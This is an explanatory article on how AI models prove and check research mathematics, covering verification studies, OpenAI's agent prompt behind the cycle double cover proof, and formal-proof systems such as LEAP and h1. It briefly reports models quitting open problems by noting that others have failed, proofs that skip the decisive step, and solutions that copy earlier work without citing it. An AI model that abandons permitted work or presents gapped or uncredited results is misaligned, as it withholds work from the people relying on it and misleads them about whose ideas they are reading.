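Research mathematics is harder to check. The team tested both methods on 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a specific error, and even with eight checks, both missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also used 16 AI-written proofs of research-level statements, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one modular check found about 16 of these and one ordinary check about 13, with similar shares of false alarms. More checks raised the modular method's count to about 17 but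 hardly changed the ordinary method's. The ordinary verifier evidently missed the same errors each time, so a rule like Huang and Yang's would give little extra protection there.

### From olympiads to research problems

In 2025, language models had already solved five of six problems at the IMO and scored 118 of 120 points on the Putnam, which left little room for improvement. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so an olympiad exam is unlikely to show much difference between two prompts for them.

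The First Proof project tests models on problems from mathematicians' own research, which no leading model could solve when the project released them. Its second round, in 2026, produced 39 proofs from four AI systems, most of which had two or three referees each. The 16 proofs in Barkallah and colleagues' test come from this round. The team left out one error-prone system and every proof on which the referees disagreed, so the 16 don't give a success rate for the round. The referees judged 3 essentially flawless and asked for major revisions to the other 13. One of the 13, about an order-reversing symmetry of certain geometric spaces, stated the decisive step with no calculation or argument, the same fault that the USAMO judges had found in o3-mini's proofs a year earlier.

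## The prompt behind the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture

On July 10, 2026, a month after First Proof published its second-round results, OpenAI announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known open problem about networks. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* credits the whole argument to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The company also published the prompt, which is about as long as the proof. The conjecture is at least 80 years old, judging by a 1987 letter from the mathematician Bill Tutte that Zhang (2026) cites in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, although most press reports called it 50 years old.

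### The conjecture on a small graph

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by lines, called edges. A cycle is a closed loop that visits no vertex twice. A cycle double cover is a list of cycles in which every edge of the graph appears exactly twice.

A triangular pyramid has corners 1, 2, 3 and 4 and an edge between every two corners. Each of its six edges borders two of the four triangular faces, so the four triangles are a cycle double cover. The loops 1-2-3-4, 1-2-4-3 and 1-3-2-4, each returning to corner 1, form another.

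Some graphs have no such cover. If a single edge joins two triangles, no cycle can include that edge, because a loop that crossed it could return only by crossing it again. Such an edge is called a bridge. The conjecture is that every graph without bridges has a cycle double cover.

The proof starts from a theorem of the 1970s. In any graph without bridges, one can label each edge with a string of three bits so that no label is 000 and the labels at each vertex add up to 000, when added bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. On the pyramid, for example, edges 12 and 34 can have the label 100, edges 13 and 24 the label 010, and edges 14 and 23 the label 110.

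The next step replaces each label with a pair of strings that differ by that label:

| Edges | Label | Pair of strings |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 34 | 100 | 000, 100 |
| 13 and 24 | 010 | 100, 110 |
| 14 and 23 | 110 | 000, 110 |

At each corner, every string now appears on two edges or on none, so the edges that carry a given string form closed loops. The string 000 gives the loop 1-2-3-4, 100 gives 1-2-4-3, and 110 gives 1-3-2-4. Every edge carries two strings, so it lies on exactly two loops.

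A standard argument reduces the conjecture to graphs that, like the pyramid, have three edges at every vertex. Suitable pairs are easy to find at any one vertex, but the vertices at the two ends of an edge must agree on its pair. This requirement gives a system of linear equations, which has a solution unless some of the equations add up to 0 = 1. GPT-5.6 showed that whenever the unknowns cancel, the remaining sum counts each edge twice, once from each end. That count is even, so the equations add up to 0 = 0 and the system always has a solution.

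### What the prompt asked for

The prompt contains no worked examples and doesn't ask for written steps or for reasoning back from the goal. Most of it is about effort and about coordinating agents, which are copies of the model that work separately and report to a lead agent.

| Part of the prompt | Closest strategy |
|---|---|
| Definitions and the exact statement | None, it states the problem |
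| Results that don't count | Marking scheme |
| Assumption that a proof exists | None, it concerns effort |
| Up to 64 agents on different approaches | Sampling many attempts, plus coordination |
| Register of approaches and blocked routes | None, it concerns coordination |
| Agents that attack each candidate proof | Self-review, with separate checkers |
| Eight hours' work and no giving up | None, it concerns effort |

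OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* begins by defining graphs, bridges and cycles, and settles small cases, for example by counting two parallel edges as a cycle. It then lists results that don't count, including proofs for special kinds of graph, reductions to another unproved conjecture, and computer checks up to a fixed size. This list works like the marking scheme in DeepSeek's prompt, except that there is no half mark for a nearly complete proof.

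OpenAI told the model to assume that a complete proof exists. This instruction names no mathematical idea, so it isn't a conceptual prompt, but it implied that the conjecture was true, which nobody knew at the time. If the conjecture had been false, the agents would have been looking for a proof that didn't exist, and they would likely have produced a convincing but wrong one.

The lead agent could run up to 64 agents at once and had to start them on substantially different approaches. It was not allowed to tell most of them which approach looked best, and it could share ideas between them only after they had developed their own.

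If all 64 agents pursued the same failed approach, they would be little more useful than one. Althoubi's results suggest that this is a risk with reasoning models, though Nitarach's mixture of prompts did not clearly improve results on olympiad problems.

The prompt also suggests eleven kinds of approach, including "flow formulations" and "algebraic viewpoints". The successful proof combines those two, since the three-bit labels are a flow and the last step is linear algebra. This list is therefore a weak conceptual prompt. It probably gave the model little new information, because flows were already a standard tool for this problem.

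The lead agent had to keep a register of approaches, grouped by their mathematical idea, and move agents away from crowded ones. When a route needed a missing lemma as hard as the conjecture itself, the lead agent had to mark it as blocked and reopen it only if an agent proposed something new. For example, the cycle double cover conjecture follows from the strong embedding conjecture, which is about drawing graphs on surfaces, but that conjecture is stronger and was also unproved, so the reduction would have made no progress.

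Other agents had to attack every candidate proof and look for seven named errors. One such error is treating a closed walk that uses an edge twice as a cycle. In a graph of two triangles joined by a bridge, for example, a closed walk can go round one triangle, cross the bridge, go round the other triangle and cross back. This walk and the two triangles together cover every edge exactly twice, but the graph has no cycle double cover. An argument that allowed such walks would "prove" that some graphs have cycle double covers when they do not.

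This is self-review with a separate checker, as in Huang and Yang's loop. Their verifier looked for general kinds of error, while these seven are specific to one problem. An expert in graph theory could have written the list without knowing how to prove the conjecture.

Under a related rule, the lead agent must reject any claim that an unproved "global compatibility statement" is routine. The hard step in the final proof is of this kind, since it shows that the choices at neighbouring vertices can be made compatible.

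OpenAI told the model to keep launching new rounds of agents when approaches failed, and to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". It let the model search the web only for ordinary background and standard theorems, and didn't allow it to answer that the problem is open. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, gives the running time as just under an hour. The run therefore ended well before the eight-hour minimum, though the instruction may have discouraged the agents from stopping early. With 64 agents running in parallel, an hour could include up to 64 hours of agent time.

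The instructions conflict on what to do after a failure. Under one rule, the lead agent should report the strongest partial result and its remaining gap, but a later rule forbids returning any partial result. The run succeeded, so the conflict made no difference here, but it may affect anyone who reuses the prompt on another problem.

### How mathematicians received the proof

The proof is correct. *The cycle double cover theorem* (Carmesin) lists several independent versions written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One is by Krystal Guo, one by Carmesin with Vaibhav Bajpai and Utku Okur, and one by OpenAI. The graph theorists Jim Geelen and Sang-il Oum also rewrote the argument to make it easier to follow. *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (Geelen, 2026) uses colours instead of strings, with two colours on each edge and every colour appearing an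 even number of times at each vertex.

Mathematicians were surprised at how short the proof is. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, quoted in The Decoder, called it "a very nice proof" that could have been found in the 1980s. Bloom suspects that people tried the most natural way to label the edges, saw the linear algebra fail, and concluded that the problem couldn't be so easy. A model keeps trying small variations after a failure like that.

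Bloom also complained about missing citations. The central ideas go back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which isn't among OpenAI's ten references, though two other papers by Jaeger are. A reader who saw only OpenAI's paper might think the model had invented the strategy. Bloom assumes the earlier work influenced the proof, which is likely but not certain. The prompt restricted what the model could look up, so any influence may have come through its training text.

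The prompt is strict about gaps in the argument but doesn't ask the model to credit earlier work. First Proof's referees saw the same fault in other systems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that several solutions to one problem borrowed phrases, terms and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, was more interested in the prompt, most of which he describes in Howlett (2026), *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, as "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". Mathematicians had noticed that models often avoid an open problem by pointing out that people have failed to solve it. Sutherland also thinks a reputation for difficulty keeps experts away from some problems, and he expects models to find more easy solutions to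 supposedly hard ones.

The prompt's contents support Sutherland's reading. Of its nine rules for managing the agents, seven are about coordination, one is about checking proofs, and one is about what agents may report. Most of the prompt is about effort and coordination, but that doesn't show that those parts produced the proof.

### What one success cannot show

To find out which instructions mattered, someone would have to run the same model on the same problem without them. OpenAI published no such run, and nobody else seems to have rerun the prompt with parts removed. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra might have found the proof from the statement of the conjecture alone, or it might have needed only the 64 agents.

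The number of attempts behind the success is also unknown, since neither the paper nor the prompt gives it. Some of the prompt's warnings, such as the one about elegant reductions that end in a lemma as hard as the conjecture, are so specific that the writers may have seen earlier runs fail in that way. If so, those failures partly shaped the published prompt, and the successful run was one of several.

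OpenAI disclosed a similar process in February 2026, when it tried an internal model on the first set of First Proof problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI reported that staff suggested that the model retry promising strategies, and that they chose the best of a few attempts on some problems. It acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

Bloom pointed out that companies attack many open problems at once and report only the successes. One later release did include the number of problems attempted. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October 2026, grouped into 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. If each family settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. It would be lower if some of the manuscripts were wrong, and about half were unverified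 at release. The model was not the one that produced the cycle double cover proof, and the figure doesn't show how much its prompts contributed.

A long prompt isn't always necessary for a result of this kind. Nikitas (2026) reports in *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών* that GPT-5.6 Pro found a counterexample to the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture after four short prompts, in the same month as the cycle double cover proof. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the problems differ and finding a counterexample may take a different kind of work from finding a proof.

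A proper rerun would need many attempts. If the full prompt succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and the bare statement in 3 of 10, two equally good prompts would still produce a gap that large about one time in 14. The test would also have to use a model trained before July 2026, because newer models may remember the proof, and block it from finding the proof online.

### Elaborate and simple set-ups for formal proofs

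Better evidence comes from problems stated in Lean, where the computer rejects every wrong proof, so researchers can count successes without referees. Several 2026 studies compared elaborate systems of prompts, tools and programs with simple ones, so they tested more than the wording of a prompt.

The largest test on open problems is from May 2026. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tried their system, AlphaProof Nexus, on 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its most capable agent solved 9 of them, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences.

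The full system develops many proof sketches in parallel, has language models rate them, and uses AlphaProof, a model trained for Lean. A basic agent that only alternates between writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same nine Erdős problems, but it cost more on the hardest ones. Because the comparison used only problems that the full system had already solved, it doesn't show whether the basic agent would have solved others.

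In June 2026, Kung, Song and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported a much larger gain in *LEAP*. Their system uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model with no special training for Lean. LEAP first tries to prove a statement directly. If that fails, it drafts a plan made of smaller lemmas and uses Lean to confirm that the lemmas would imply the statement. It then calls the model again to assess whether the lemmas are any easier than the original statement. LEAP stores all lemmas in a shared record so that different plans can reuse them.

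The researchers tested it on 60 olympiad-style problems, half of them basic and half advanced.

| Set-up with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 128 separate attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| One attempt, with up to 20 revisions after Lean's errors | 36.6% | not reported |
| LEAP without the shared record | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| Full LEAP, two runs | 83.3% | 56.7% |

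The full LEAP system solved 42 of the 60 problems, while 128 separate attempts solved 7. A single attempt with access to Lean's error messages did better than 128 without it. The shared record accounts for eight of LEAP's 42 solutions, and most of the rest of its lead comes from planning, feedback and repeated work.

Kung and colleagues also tested a rule much like OpenAI's ban on lemmas as hard as the conjecture. They removed the model call that judges the plans and reran LEAP on A5, one of the hardest problems of the 2025 Putnam contest. LEAP had solved A5 within two runs with the judge, but it failed in all eight runs without it. In one failed run, it expanded the definitions in a statement, reversed the expansion, and proposed the original statement as a new lemma. This is direct evidence that such a check can help, but it comes from one problem and one system.

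Much of LEAP's gain may be specific to Lean. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct proof in ordinary language to translate, its scores over 128 attempts stayed at 20.0% and 3.3%. Its main difficulty was therefore writing valid Lean. OpenAI's prompt asked for a proof in ordinary language, so that difficulty doesn't arise there.

LEAP's simplest baselines were also weak, because they had little or no chance to work with Lean. In October 2026, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues at Meta presented a stronger baseline in *h1*. Their loop, also called h1, gives a model an efficient way to edit a Lean file, see errors after every edit and search the library of known results. If Lean rejects the final proof, the model summarises what it has learned and continues until it succeeds or reaches its spending limit. The loop doesn't require the model to plan or split the problem.

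With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, including A5, at about $7 per problem. LEAP had also solved all 12 with the same model, while 128 separate attempts without feedback had solved none. So LEAP needed a judge of plans to solve A5, but the model could solve it without one.

Moalla and colleagues also compared their loop with AlphaProof Nexus on five of the open Erdős problems, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in every system:

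| Set-up | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full AlphaProof Nexus | 76% | $317 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

All three systems solved each of the five problems at least once. On a sixth, Erdős problem 125, the full system kept its advantage, and all 16 attempts by h1 ended when Lean ran out of time. This fits the May result that the elaborate system is most useful on the hardest problems.

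### A test of telling the model not to give up

A smaller experiment in the same study is the closest thing to a controlled test of OpenAI's persistence instructions. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on six open Erdős problems with two sets of prompts. The brief prompts were one line each. The detailed prompts described the tools, forbade changes to the statement, and instructed the model not to give up just because a problem is open. They also instructed the model call that writes the summaries not to endorse giving up. With at most $150 per attempt, one attempt with the detailed prompts did better than six with the brief ones.

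So instructions about effort, even without any mathematics in them, can probably matter a great deal on open problems. But the detailed prompts changed several things at once, and their descriptions of the tools may have helped as much as the encouragement. The test also covered only six problems.

A program can also make a model keep working. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 of 100 advanced algebra problems. Replacing the tool's prompt and file tools with those of h1 raised this to 73, but in Claude Code the model could still stop without submitting its proof or give up after a rejection. The full h1 loop, which sends the model back to work after every rejected proof, raised the score to 83.

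Unlike OpenAI's prompt, h1 also accepts a proof that the statement is false, where the set-up supports it. This exposed several errors in a public collection of formal conjectures. For example, the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture lacked a condition, and h1 produced a short disproof of the statement as written. A model that had to assume the statement was true could have spent its whole budget trying to prove it.

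The nearest comparison for proofs in ordinary language is First Proof's second round, in which Abouzaid and colleagues gave the same ten research problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three academic systems that call public models many times and check the results. Referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. The organizers concluded that an academic team can improve on the underlying model's proofs, but at substantial financial cost. They did not give the plain model the same budget for repeated attempts, so some of the improvement may come from the extra spending.
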